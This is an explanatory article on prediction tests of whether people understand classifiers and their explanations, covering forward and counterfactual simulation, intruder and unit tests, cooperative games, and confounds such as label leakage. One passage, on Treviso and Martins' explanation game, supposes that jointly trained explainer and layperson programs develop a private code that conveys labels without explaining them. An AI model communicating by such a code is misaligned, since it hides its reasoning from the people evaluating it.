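# Guessing games and prediction tasks as tests of whether people understand a classifier

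## What does it mean to test understanding by prediction?

A prediction test is an experiment in which people guess the outputs of a machine-learning model. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such models understandable, run these tests to find out whether people have learned from an explanation how a model behaves. A participant studies examples of the model's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicts its outputs for new inputs. The researchers use the share of correct guesses to measure how well the participant understands the model.

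Most of the models in these experiments are classifiers. A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "beagle" or "tabby cat" for a photograph. Suppose a bank uses one to sort loan applications. The input is an applicant's income, existing debts and years with the current employer, and the label is "grant" or "refuse". An applicant with an income of £30,000, debts of £12,000 and six years in the same job gets "refuse". The rule behind that label came from a training procedure, not from anyone at the bank. The procedure adjusted the classifier's internal numbers until its labels fitted the record of past loans. A large neural network has millions of these numbers, and a printout of them would not help the applicant understand the refusal.

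### Kinds of explanation

In this field, an explanation is information given to a person about why a model gave an output. Explanations come in several forms, which let a person work out quite different things.

Many explanations are lists of weights. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one such method, LIME. It makes many altered copies of one input, for instance by deleting words from a text at random, and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to those outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily and keeping only a few features. In the paper's medical example, a sneeze and a headache have weights in favour of "flu", and the absence of fatigue has a weight against it. For the loan applicant, such a list might show her low income and her debts counting towards refusal and her six years in the job counting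 against it.

Heatmaps do a similar job for images by overlaying marks on the regions important to the output. *Grad-CAM* (2016) presents one way to make a coarse heatmap from gradients, which measure how strongly the score for a label such as "dog" responds to small changes inside the network.

A list of weights does not show which other inputs it applies to. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) describe a classifier that labels the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive. LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight there, and a reader might wrongly expect the same in "not good". Their alternative is an if-then rule, which they call an anchor. A rule that holds for an input is an anchor if random variations on that input for which the rule also holds get the same label with a probability of at least some threshold, which they set at 95%. The rule gives no guidance about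 inputs that do not meet its conditions. One anchor they computed for a model of real lending data was that a credit score of 649 or less leads to the label "bad loan". For the bank's applicant, the rule might be that the bank refuses anyone with an income under £35,000 and debts over £10,000.

Other explanations compare the input with examples. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that compares parts of a picture with typical parts of each class, called prototypes, and adds up the resemblances to choose a label. The comparison is both the explanation and how the model computes its output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) adapted the idea to text and tables, showing people the stored case that most resembles the input. For example, a loan applicant would see an earlier applicant with a similar file.

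A comparison can also cross the decision boundary, the line between inputs that get different labels. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling a refused applicant that they would have been accepted with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. This describes how the output depends on outside facts without revealing how the model works inside. Hase and Bansal's version lists successive edits to the input, with the model's score at each step, until the label changes.

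Finally, an explanation can be a written reason, such as "income too low to carry further debt". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) described systems in which one model makes the decisions and a second, trained to reproduce people's explanations, writes the reasons. He warned that these reasons may be plausible without describing what the first model did. The same concern applies to language models, which now often write the reasons for their own outputs.

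Lipton's warning is about faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Most of the explanations above are also local, meaning they explain one output rather than the whole classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues ask only that an explanation match the model's behaviour near the input in question, because in most cases only a complete description of the model could be faithful everywhere.

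### Two senses of simulatability

Under Lipton's strict definition, a model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's internal numbers and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. He pointed out that simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type, since a very deep decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions) could be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

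Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested the strict sense. They asked 1,000 people online to run small models by hand, using worksheets for the arithmetic, and then to say what the output would be if one of the input numbers changed slightly. For this "what if" question, participants could look at their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it. Slack and colleagues chose the inputs so that random guessing would score 50%. The table gives the results for the 930 participants whose answers they analysed.

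| Model | Correct when running the model | Correct after a small change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) | 64% | 62% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% |

The 54% is not significantly better than chance. These networks were tiny, yet some participants needed more than half an hour for one of them. Nobody could do the same for a network with millions of internal numbers.

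Most current research uses "simulatability" more loosely, to mean how well a person can predict a model's outputs by any means. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), DARPA, the US defence research agency, adopted a similar definition for its explainable-AI programme, namely a user's ability to predict a model's behaviour from its explanation. If *h*(*x*) is the person's guess for input *x* and *f*(*x*) is the model's output, simulatability in this looser sense is the share of test inputs for which *h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*). *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) also lets *h*(*x*) be blank when the explanation gives the person no basis for a guess.

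Under this definition, a person must predict the classifier's output, even when that output is wrong. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. Its LIME explanation showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and happened to appear almost only in the atheism group. Someone who understands this classifier should expect it to label a devout message "Atheism" if the words in its header favor that label. A person who judges the same message by its content would classify it correctly but fail to predict the classifier's output.

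Researchers elicit the guesses through two main tasks. In forward prediction (also called forward simulation), the participant sees an input and says what the model will output. For example, the bank's next applicant has an income of £33,000, debts of £15,000 and one year in the job, and the participant says whether the classifier will grant or refuse the application. In counterfactual prediction (also called counterfactual simulation), the participant already knows the output for one input and says what the model will output after a change to it. For example, the participant knows that the classifier refused the first applicant and says whether the label will change if she pays her debts down to £2,000 and everything else stays the same. Participants can use the anchor from earlier to answer the forward question, because the new applicant meets both of its conditions, but not the counterfactual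 question, because the first applicant no longer meets one of them after the change. A list of weights would at least suggest that the change helps her, though perhaps not whether it helps enough to change the label.

In this literature, "counterfactual" can thus describe either an explanation that participants read or a prediction that they make. A study can use either or both. The two tasks have carried over to newer systems with little change. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines them in the same way for language models and uses counterfactual prediction in its experiments.

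### Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels

Both tasks appear in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which much of the later work cites. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers judged whether a model was interpretable largely by a sense of knowing it when they saw it, and proposed three levels of evaluation instead.

At the most demanding level, real users do the real task. Doctors diagnose patients with the help of a model and its explanations, or loan officers look for applicants whom the classifier wrongly refused, and the researcher checks whether they do better. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a high standard for comparison, which is how much explanations written by people would have helped with the same task. This level tests the system on the job it was built for, but experts' time is expensive.

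Prediction tests belong to the middle level, which keeps human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can take part. Doshi-Velez and Kim list forward and counterfactual simulation here, along with a task in which people pick the better of two explanations. They specify that in forward simulation the participant must predict the model's output "regardless of the true output".

At the third level, researchers replace the user study with a proxy metric, a score computed from the explanation itself, such as the number of features in a list or the depth of a tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the score tracks something people benefit from, though they also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical. Slack and colleagues ran such an experiment on one candidate score, the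 number of operations a model performs on an input. Participants took longer as the count rose, but their accuracy fell clearly only for decision trees.

A result from the middle level applies in practice only to the extent that the simplified task keeps the features that matter in the real one. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed identifying those features as an open problem. For example, someone who predicts the bank's classifier well might still be poor at spotting applicants it treats unfairly.

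Few researchers have worked at either of the levels that involve people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 matched their search terms for human evaluation, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) reported a study with people. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it must have missed some studies, but Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold undercount would raise the figure only to 7%. Many of the 128 did little more than ask participants whether they found an explanation clear, which is a much weaker test of understanding than asking them to make predictions.

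The counterfactual task has changed since 2017. Doshi-Velez and Kim described a task in which participants see an input, an output and an explanation, and must say what to change to get a different output. In the loan example, participants would say what the applicant should do to get approved. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allowed for "related variants", and later studies give participants the change and ask them to predict the output. Hase and Bansal said they made this switch because it scales better than collecting people's own edits. Predictions are easier to mark because each is either right or wrong, while an open question has many right answers and the researcher must run each one through the model to check it.

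Asking participants to predict the effect of a change, rather than suggest one, also alters what they need to know. A participant who suggests an income of £500,000 may well get the desired label without knowing where the boundary lies. Predicting the effect of a modest rise requires a more precise understanding of the classifier, although random guessing between two labels is right half the time. Hase and Bansal believed they were the first to measure counterfactual simulatability for machine-learning models. Slack and colleagues had asked a similar "what if" question a year earlier, but their participants worked from the model itself, not from an explanation of it.

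### Measuring what an explanation adds

People can learn a fair amount about a classifier just by looking at its outputs. A test of explanations therefore needs a no-explanation baseline, which is how well people predict the model when they see the same examples without explanations. The effect of the explanations is the difference:

effect = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

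Suppose participants study 16 past applications with the bank classifier's labels and then predict its output for 32 new ones. On average they get 20 right, or 62.5%. With explanations added to the same 16 applications, they get 24 right, or 75%, so the explanations raise accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. Comparing the 75% with the 50% expected from a coin toss would wrongly attribute 25 points to the explanations, because participants already scored 12.5 points above chance with the labeled examples alone.

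Hase and Bansal tested the same people before and after they saw explanations. This removes differences in ability between groups, but participants have had more practice by the second round. The other common design gives some participants no explanations, as *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) did with a classifier that labelled inputs as forged or authentic. This avoids the practice effect but needs more people. In either design, one person's result is weak evidence, because a score on 32 items has a standard error of about eight percentage points. A gain of 12.5 points is credible only as an average over many participants.

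### The argument for the test

Researchers cannot observe understanding directly, and people may be mistaken when they say they have understood. Psychologists call a person's inner picture of how a process or system works a mental model, and *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) applies the term to a user's understanding of an AI system. The argument for prediction tests is that a good explanation gives its reader an accurate mental model of the classifier, and therefore correct expectations about what it will do. A researcher can check those expectations against the classifier's outputs. The cases have to be new, because anyone can memorise that the applicant with £30,000 was refused, but only someone who has grasped the rule behind the refusal, or a good part of it, can apply it to an applicant they have never seen.

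Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in 2018 that people can hardly claim to understand a model if "they consistently think they know what it will do ...". Slack and colleagues likewise treated their tasks as a minimum requirement for an interpretable model. Hase and Bansal make the stronger claim that a person who can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs understands why it produces its outputs. This claim is harder to support with a prediction test, since a participant might guess well from general knowledge of lending, and knowing what a classifier will do may not amount to knowing why.

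The test also checks the explanation and its reader together. An explanation that misdescribes the classifier should lead people to wrong guesses, and a perfectly accurate one that nobody can follow should leave their guesses no better than before. A measure of faithfulness alone would catch only the first problem. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* presents simulatability as a shift of attention from faithfulness to usefulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports another view, that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness. On this view, both measure how well the model's outputs can be recovered from the explanation, but in simulatability a human or a language model acting as judge must do the recovering. On either view, a low score alone does not show whether the explanation was wrong or the reader could not use it.

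## Which guessing games have been used, and what does each ask of the participant?

Forward and counterfactual prediction are the two basic tasks, but researchers have asked people to guess many other things about a model. The table lists the main tasks. The chance level is the average score from random guessing.

| Task | What the participant sees | What they must guess | Chance level | What success would show |
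|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction | An input, with or without an explanation | The model's output | 50% with two labels | They can anticipate outputs, including wrong ones |
| Error prediction | An input, with or without an explanation | Whether the model gets it right | 50% | They know where the model fails |
| Naming the wrong label | An input that the model got wrong, and a list of labels | Which wrong label it gave | One in the number of labels listed | They know what the model confuses with what |
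| Counterfactual prediction | An input, its output and a changed version of the input | The output after the change | 50% with two labels | They know what the output depends on |
| Choice among explained outputs | An input and an explanation for each of several possible outputs | Which output the model gave | 25% with four options | Explanations of real outputs look different from the others |
| Word intruder | Six words | The word from outside the topic | 17% | The model's topic makes sense to people |
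| Topic intruder | The start of a document and four topics | The topic the model did not assign to it | 25% | The model's view of the document matches theirs |
| Two-image unit test | Images that strongly activate a unit, and two new images | Which new image activates it more | 50% | They know roughly what the unit responds to |
| Message game | A few words from a text | The classifier's label for the text | 50% with two labels | The words convey the label |
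| Twenty Questions | A set of images, and a model's answers about one of them | Which image the answers are about | One in the number of images | Player and model work well together |
| Cooperative quiz | Part of a question, and a computer's guesses and explanations | The answer to the question | Close to 0% | Player and computer work well together |

Error prediction and forward prediction are equivalent when there are only two possible labels and the participant knows the right one. For example, if she knows that a loan applicant would have repaid, so that "grant" was the right label, and predicts that the bank's classifier got this case wrong, she has also predicted that its label was "refuse". With more than two labels, the tasks differ. Someone might expect an image classifier to get a photograph of a beagle wrong without knowing whether the label will be "basset" or "tabby cat". Error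 prediction also works best with a balanced sample, in which researchers choose test items so that the model is right on half of them. If the model were right on 90% of the items, a participant could score 90% by answering "right" every time.

The tasks in the lower half of the table are more like games, and people can win some of them without learning much about the model.

### The intruder test

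*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the intruder test for topic models, which find themes in a large collection of texts without human labels. A topic assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary, and the model describes each document as a mixture of topics. Researchers usually judged these models by how well they predicted the words of unseen documents, and assumed that the topics meant something to readers.

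In the word version of the test, a participant sees six words in random order and picks the one that does not belong. Five are the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but probable in another, so participants cannot spot it just because it is a rare word. Most people quickly find "apple" among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". If the five words have nothing in common, people pick more or less at random. A topic's score is the share of participants who find the intruder.

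In the topic version, the participant reads a document's title and first few sentences and sees four topics, each represented by eight words. Three are the topics with the largest shares in the document, according to the model, and the fourth is a random topic with a low share. Some wrong answers are worse than others here, and the score takes this into account. If θ(*t*) is the share of topic *t* in the document, the score is the average over participants of

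log θ(true intruder) − log θ(topic chosen)

The score is 0 if everyone finds the intruder, and it falls further below 0 when people reject topics that the model weights heavily in the document.

Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia, and eight crowd workers did each task. The correlated topic model was generally best at predicting unseen text, which is the usual measure, but generally did worst on both intruder tests, so the usual measure did not capture a property of the topics that mattered to readers.

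Doshi-Velez and Kim count the intruder test as forward prediction, because the participant has to tell the model's true output from a corrupted one. But the participants never study the model. They are told to go by the meanings of the words, so they rely on what they already know about animals or politics. One topic in the *New York Times* articles grouped "taxis" with "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican". Seven out of eight participants chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words. The test measures how well the model's groupings match those that people would make. Someone who had studied the model might have known that "taxis" belonged to the topic, but the test is not designed to detect that knowledge.

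Researchers now use the test on features inside neural networks. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, applied it to SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They first trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The participant sees five short excerpts, four of which activate a given feature, and has to find the fifth, the intruder. Highlights mark the words that activate the feature, and the intruder has random words highlighted so that it does not stand out. Across 56 features, people found the intruder 65% of the time, against a chance level of 20%. This rose to 78% for excerpts that activated the feature most strongly. The participants were Paulo and Belrose themselves, so other people might do worse.

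An intruder can stand out for reasons unrelated to the feature. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that removes more of these cues, for a protein model and with an automated judge in place of people. The intruder's marks copy a real pattern from the feature under test, so their number, spacing and position look genuine. Even so, the feature was active somewhere in the supposed intruder in 5.8% of the 5,640 trials. For one feature this happened in 22 of its 24 trials, so its low score was weak evidence of whether the feature made sense.

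### The two-image unit test

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict the activation of a single unit in the image classifier Inception V1. A unit is a part of the network that responds to one learned pattern, such as stripes or a dog's face, and its activation measures how strongly it responds to an image. In the main version of the test, participants see reference images that activate the unit strongly and others that activate it very little, then choose which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. Borowski and colleagues took the two photographs from opposite ends of the unit's activation range to find out how well people could do under the best conditions.

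The reference images served as the explanation. Some were synthetic, which a computer makes by starting from noise and changing the pixels until the unit's activation is as high as possible. Many researchers used synthetic images to study image classifiers, and Borowski and colleagues included ordinary photographs as a simple baseline. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% with no reference images. Experts did no better than lay people. The first experiment had only ten participants, but a second with 23 gave the same ranking.

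A correct choice shows that the participant has recognised what the reference images have in common, but not that they can predict the classifier's label. A person may know that a unit responds to dogs' faces without knowing how much it contributes to the label "beagle".

The task is also easy in one respect, because the two photographs can differ in many ways. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore tested whether people could predict the effect of a change. They made two copies of one photograph and covered a different square in each. One square hid the part that mattered most to the unit's activation, and the other hid a part that mattered least. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. If the unit responds to dogs' heads, for example, that should be the copy with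 the head still visible.

The 323 crowd workers found this much harder. They were right 60% of the time without reference images, 67% with synthetic ones and 66% to 67% with the alternatives, including photographs. The synthetic images had no clear advantage here, although some researchers had thought that they isolate what causes a unit to respond. People without reference images had no information about the unit, but they might have reached 60% by assuming, for instance, that covering the main object matters more than covering a patch of sky.

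Later work used these tests to compare models. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) applied the original version to nine models and found that larger models and larger training sets did not make units easier to predict. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used the covered-square version and found that a vision transformer, a newer type of network, was harder to predict than two older networks.

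However, a comparison between models is only fair if people would do equally well on each of them without useful explanations. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, checked this for two of the nine models in the 2023 comparison, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. They still had the weakly activating images, and could use these to rule out one of the two options. If those images show corn, for example, the new photograph of corn is probably the wrong choice. ResNet-50 scored higher in the 2023 comparison, with 83% to ViT-B/32's 80%, but ViT-B/32 was further above its own baseline, by about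 26 points compared with 23.

Colin and colleagues proposed two tasks that participants can't solve by eliminating a wrong option. In one, participants see what activates a feature, then click where they expect it to be active in a new image. A click on a spot with average activation scores 0.5, so features that cover small and large areas are scored on the same scale. In the other, participants describe the feature in their own words, and the researchers measure how well each description fits the images and how closely different people's descriptions agree.

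They ran both tasks on features from six vision transformers, with 377 participants. The median clicking score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 86 for a model trained on labelled images and 71 for DINOv2, a general-purpose model trained without labels. But participants were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features. The clicking task may also have a shortcut, since a person who always clicks on the most prominent object could well score above 0.5.

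### The explainer and the layperson

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, treat explanation as communication between two players. A classifier labels a text. The explainer, who knows the text and the label, picks out a few words and sends them to the layperson. The layperson sees only the message and has to recover the classifier's label. If *C* is the classifier, *E* the explainer and *L* the layperson, the players succeed on a text *x* when

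*L*(*E*(*x*, *C*(*x*))) = *C*(*x*)

and their score is the share of texts on which this happens.

Either player can be a person or a program. In the main test with people, two annotators played the layperson for 200 film reviews and 200 pairs of sentences. They saw the chosen words in random order and had to guess the classifier's label. For film reviews, the label was either positive or negative. For sentence pairs, they also saw the whole second sentence, and the possible labels were that the first sentence implied it, contradicted it or did neither.

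The table compares three explainers. The first picks the words to which the classifier's output is most sensitive. The second uses attention, the weights inside the classifier that determine how much each word counts. The third is a program that Treviso and Martins trained, together with a machine layperson, to win the game.

| Explainer | Reviews: human layperson | Reviews: machine layperson | Sentence pairs: human layperson | Sentence pairs: machine layperson |
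|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive words | 73.5% | 84.5% | 65.8% | 72.5% |
| Highest attention | 89.3% | 93.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Trained with the layperson | 96.8% | 98.5% | 58.0% | 93.5% |

Two programs that train together can win by developing a code. The explainer might send "film" whenever the label is positive and "plot" whenever it is negative. The layperson would then recover every label, but the words would not explain the classifier's decisions. To discourage this, Treviso and Martins banned very common words such as "the" from the messages and hid the classifier's label from the explainer most of the time during training. They also rewarded the explainer for predicting the classifier's internal state.

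These precautions may not have been enough for the sentence pairs. The machine layperson recovered 93.5% of the labels, while people recovered only 58%, their worst result with any of the explainers. Treviso and Martins concluded that this task needs more sophisticated explainers, but a private code between the two programs would also produce this gap.

On the film reviews, people guessed very well from messages of fewer than three words on average. But a message can reveal the label without showing how the classifier reached it. If the message is "wonderful", anyone will guess that the label was positive, even if the classifier relied on something else in the review. The explainer also selects the words after the classifier has produced the label, so a layperson who wins every round may be unable to predict the classifier's output for a new review without a message.

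For images, *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (2021) adapts Peek-a-boom, a similar game in which one player uncovers parts of a picture and the other guesses what it shows. In the adaptation, a heatmap replaces the first player. A crowd worker sees the 5% of pixels that the heatmap ranks as most important and chooses between the correct label, several wrong ones and "I don't know". After a wrong or uncertain answer, more pixels appear. A heatmap does well if people can name the label early, which favours heatmaps that mark easily recognisable things. If a classifier recognised cows by the grass around them, a heatmap that accurately marked the grass would do badly.

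### Games with a machine partner

In other games the player and the model work together, and the researchers measure how well the team does. *Can You Explain That?* (2019) introduced a version of Twenty Questions. The player sees a set of images and tries to identify the secret one by asking questions about it in ordinary language. A visual question-answering model takes the secret image and each question as input and gives a short answer. Some of its answers are wrong, so the player has to decide which ones to rely on. Players score more points for using fewer questions.

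Some games also included explanations of the answers, such as heatmaps of the regions the model attended to most. Showing a heatmap for only the secret image would reveal which image it was, so in the controlled setting players saw explanations for all the images and had to judge which one best fitted the answer.

Sixty-nine crowd workers played in this setting. They won 66.7% of their games with attention heatmaps and 64.9% without explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across all types, explanations raised both win rates and scores. They could be particularly useful when most of the model's answers were wrong, because a few correct explanations were enough to improve on games without any.

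A player's win rate in this game depends on the model's accuracy, the player's choice of questions and how similar the images are. If the model never made mistakes, a player could win almost every game without knowing anything about how it worked. Comparing games with and without explanations removes most of these influences, but the difference still measures how much the explanations helped people find the image rather than how much they learned about the model.

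Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *What can AI do for me?*, tackled the same problem with a quiz. In Quizbowl, players see or hear a question one word at a time, with the hardest clues first. They can interrupt at any moment to answer, and they gain ten points if they are right and lose five if they are wrong. Each player had a computer teammate that updated its guesses every four words, but the player alone decided when to interrupt and what to answer. There were three kinds of help:

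- the computer's ten best guesses, with scores
- highlights on the important words in the question
- passages from the training data that supported the best guess

Feng and Boyd-Graber randomly varied which kinds of help each player saw from question to question. They fitted a weighted sum to the results, with separate terms for the player, the question, the combination of help and the moment of the interruption. The terms for the player and the question account for differences in skill and difficulty, so the term for each combination estimates how much that help changed the chance of a correct answer. They analysed 1,983 answers from 30 quiz enthusiasts and 600 from 30 novices. The most useful single kind of help was highlights for the enthusiasts and passages for the novices.

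The novices interrupted much later than the enthusiasts unless they had help, in which case they interrupted at about the same point but were less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber concluded that novices trusted the computer too much, while experts were better at ignoring bad suggestions. Experts sometimes made the opposite mistake. Three of them rejected the correct guess "Copernicus" when the supporting passage mentioned that a preface to his book was "not actually by him".

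A player who accepts or rejects the computer's guess is in effect predicting whether it is wrong. But the game records only the final answer, and a player who already knows the answer doesn't need to make that prediction. Feng and Boyd-Graber acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of a player's improvement with an explanation comes from using it. Still, the task is real and its participants play it for fun, so it meets the most demanding of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels. The game is therefore good evidence about whether explanations are useful, but weaker evidence about whether players understand the computer.

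One way to separate the two is to ask players about their partner after the game. Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020) did this with a word-guessing game in *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*. The partner was WordBot, a program that gave one-word hints about a target word, rather than a classifier. After five or ten rounds, 89 crowd workers answered questions about how they thought WordBot worked.

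The more successful half of players had more accurate beliefs about WordBot. They were less likely to think that it remembered earlier games or adjusted its hints in response to wrong guesses, neither of which was generally true. People who played ten rounds knew no more about WordBot than people who played five, so practice alone did not seem to improve their understanding. The study cannot show whether accurate beliefs helped people win or winning taught them more about WordBot. Even the more successful players tended to be unsure rather than correct.

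### A game of fooling the classifier

*Breakable Machine* (2025) presents a game for school classrooms in which each student gets a target label, such as "doctor", and tries to make a classifier assign it to their webcam image with high confidence. Students can put on glasses, change the lighting or hold up an object, and a heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the output.

This game is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's original counterfactual task, except that the classifier checks each attempt immediately, so students can win by trial and error. A student may pick up the right object by chance without knowing why it worked. Students could show that they do know by predicting the label before each attempt. The 2025 paper describes the game's design and leaves measuring learning to future work.

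## How can a participant score well without understanding the classifier?

A confound is anything other than understanding that changes the score in a prediction test. Most confounds make people seem to understand a classifier when they don't, though one or two hide real understanding. Hase and Bansal designed their 2020 experiments to account for several confounds, and Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) added remedies for others in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, but the remedies have drawbacks too.

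### Explanations that give away the answer

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of forward prediction, participants see an explanation of the output they have to predict. Hase and Bansal pointed out that this makes the task trivial with many kinds of explanation. LIME, for example, includes an estimate of the classifier's probability for a label, so participants can read off the answer, a problem known as label leakage. According to Hase and Bansal, three studies from 2018 and 2019 had used the same inputs for the explanations and the test. Colin and colleagues describe the extreme case, a heatmap that encodes only the classifier's label. People who saw it would predict every output correctly without learning anything about how the classifier works.

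The usual remedy is to show explanations only while participants are learning, then test them on new inputs without explanations. This makes the test much harder, because participants have to remember what they learned and work out whether it applies. If the bank's explanations all concern applicants with low incomes and large debts, they may be accurate but still not help participants predict the decision for an applicant who earns £90,000.

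Counterfactual prediction avoids part of the problem. Participants predict the output for a changed input, but the explanation is about the original input, whose output they already know. Hase and Bansal could therefore leave the explanation on view while people made their predictions.

Another option is to use explanations that cannot reveal the label. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people lines that wandered up and down a chart. Each line contained either a peak that made it class A or a valley that made it class B, among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap marked where to look but not whether the feature there was a peak or a valley, so it could stay on view during the test. The task was less realistic because the labels came from this rule rather than from a trained classifier.

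Researchers have also tried to correct for leakage afterwards. Hase and colleagues proposed sorting explanations by whether they reveal the label, measuring predictions separately for each group, and averaging the two results. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi and colleagues (2020) doubted that averaging solves the problem, especially when trivial explanations leak the label.

### Answering with the true label

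Suppose a participant ignores the classifier and simply gives the label that she thinks is right. If the classifier is usually right and so is she, they will usually agree. Let *a* be the probability that the classifier is right and *h* the probability that she is. With two labels, they agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong label to give. If their errors are independent, so that an error by one makes an error by the other no more or less likely, then

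agreement = *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use this formula for the overlap to expect by chance between any two observers. If the classifier and the participant are each right 90% of the time, the agreement is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. She gets this score without a thought for the model. (With more than two labels they can be wrong in different ways, so the figure lies between 81% and 82%.)

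The remedy is a balanced sample, which sets *a* to 0.5. The agreement is then

0.5*h* + 0.5(1 − *h*) = 0.5

If the test examples are balanced so that the classifier is right on half of them, a participant who guesses that it will always agree with her own answer scores 50%, however good she is at the task. Hase and Bansal's classifiers were right about 81% of the time on film reviews and 83% on income records. Without balancing, a person who was right 90% of the time would have scored about 75% on the reviews and 77% on the records with this strategy.

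Even when a sample has equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, a participant can score well by always choosing the same label. If all of the bank classifier's errors in the sample were wrongful refusals, and its correct outputs were half "grant" and half "refuse", then 75% of its outputs would be "refuse", and a participant who always chose "refuse" would score 75%. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs for each label. In their counterfactual test, participants could also have repeated the output for the original input. Hase and Bansal prevented this from working by choosing changes that left the label the same half the time.

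The 50% figure depends on the participant's errors being independent of the classifier's. Some items may be hard for both. If the participant is right on 95% of the items the classifier gets right, but on only 60% of those it gets wrong, then on a balanced sample she agrees with the classifier on 95% of the first group and 40% of the second, or 67.5% overall. Geirhos and colleagues measured how often people and image classifiers make errors on the same pictures. For line drawings, and for pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the overlap was close to chance. Independence was a reasonable assumption for those people and networks, but it can fail badly elsewhere. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, language models used in place of participants scored above 70% on several balanced datasets before seeing any of the classifier's outputs. A no-explanation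 baseline controls for shared errors, since they raise the score both with and without explanations.

Balancing also changes what the score means. The bank's classifier might be wrong on one applicant in ten, but it is wrong on half the applicants in a balanced test. The table compares two imaginary participants.

| Participant | Correct guesses when the classifier is right | Correct guesses when it is wrong | Score on a balanced sample | Score in ordinary use |
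|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the true label | 90% | 10% | 50% | 82% |
| Has learned where the classifier fails | 80% | 60% | 70% | 78% |

The second participant knows far more about the classifier, yet the first would predict it better on an ordinary day at the bank. A balanced score therefore measures knowledge about the classifier, not how often someone would predict it correctly in practice. If researchers report the two middle columns separately, readers can work out both the balanced score and the accuracy to expect in practice.

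A balanced sample also needs plenty of errors, and accurate classifiers make few. For one experiment, Colin and colleagues chose photographs of kit foxes and red foxes because the classifier often confused the two. The results may not apply to animals that the classifier rarely gets wrong.

Researchers can also choose a task where participants don't know the right label. Colin and colleagues used leaves from two plant families that lay people cannot tell apart by shape, and Baer and colleagues' charts meant nothing outside the experiment. This stops participants from scoring well just by giving the right label, but it also tests them without the prior knowledge they would bring to a real classifier.

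Colin and colleagues also left the true labels out of the training examples, arguing that they serve no purpose and can bias participants. Hase and Bansal had included the labels. Showing them can help, because a person who cannot tell a kit fox from a red fox has no other way to see which outputs are errors.

### Practice between rounds

In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants studied 16 examples of the classifier's outputs and predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. Hase and Bansal wrote that any improvement could come only from the explanations.

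Colin and colleagues disagreed because everyone did the two rounds in the same order, so by the second round people had also seen the examples again and had more practice at the task. Colin and colleagues instead gave each participant only one condition, with or without explanations.

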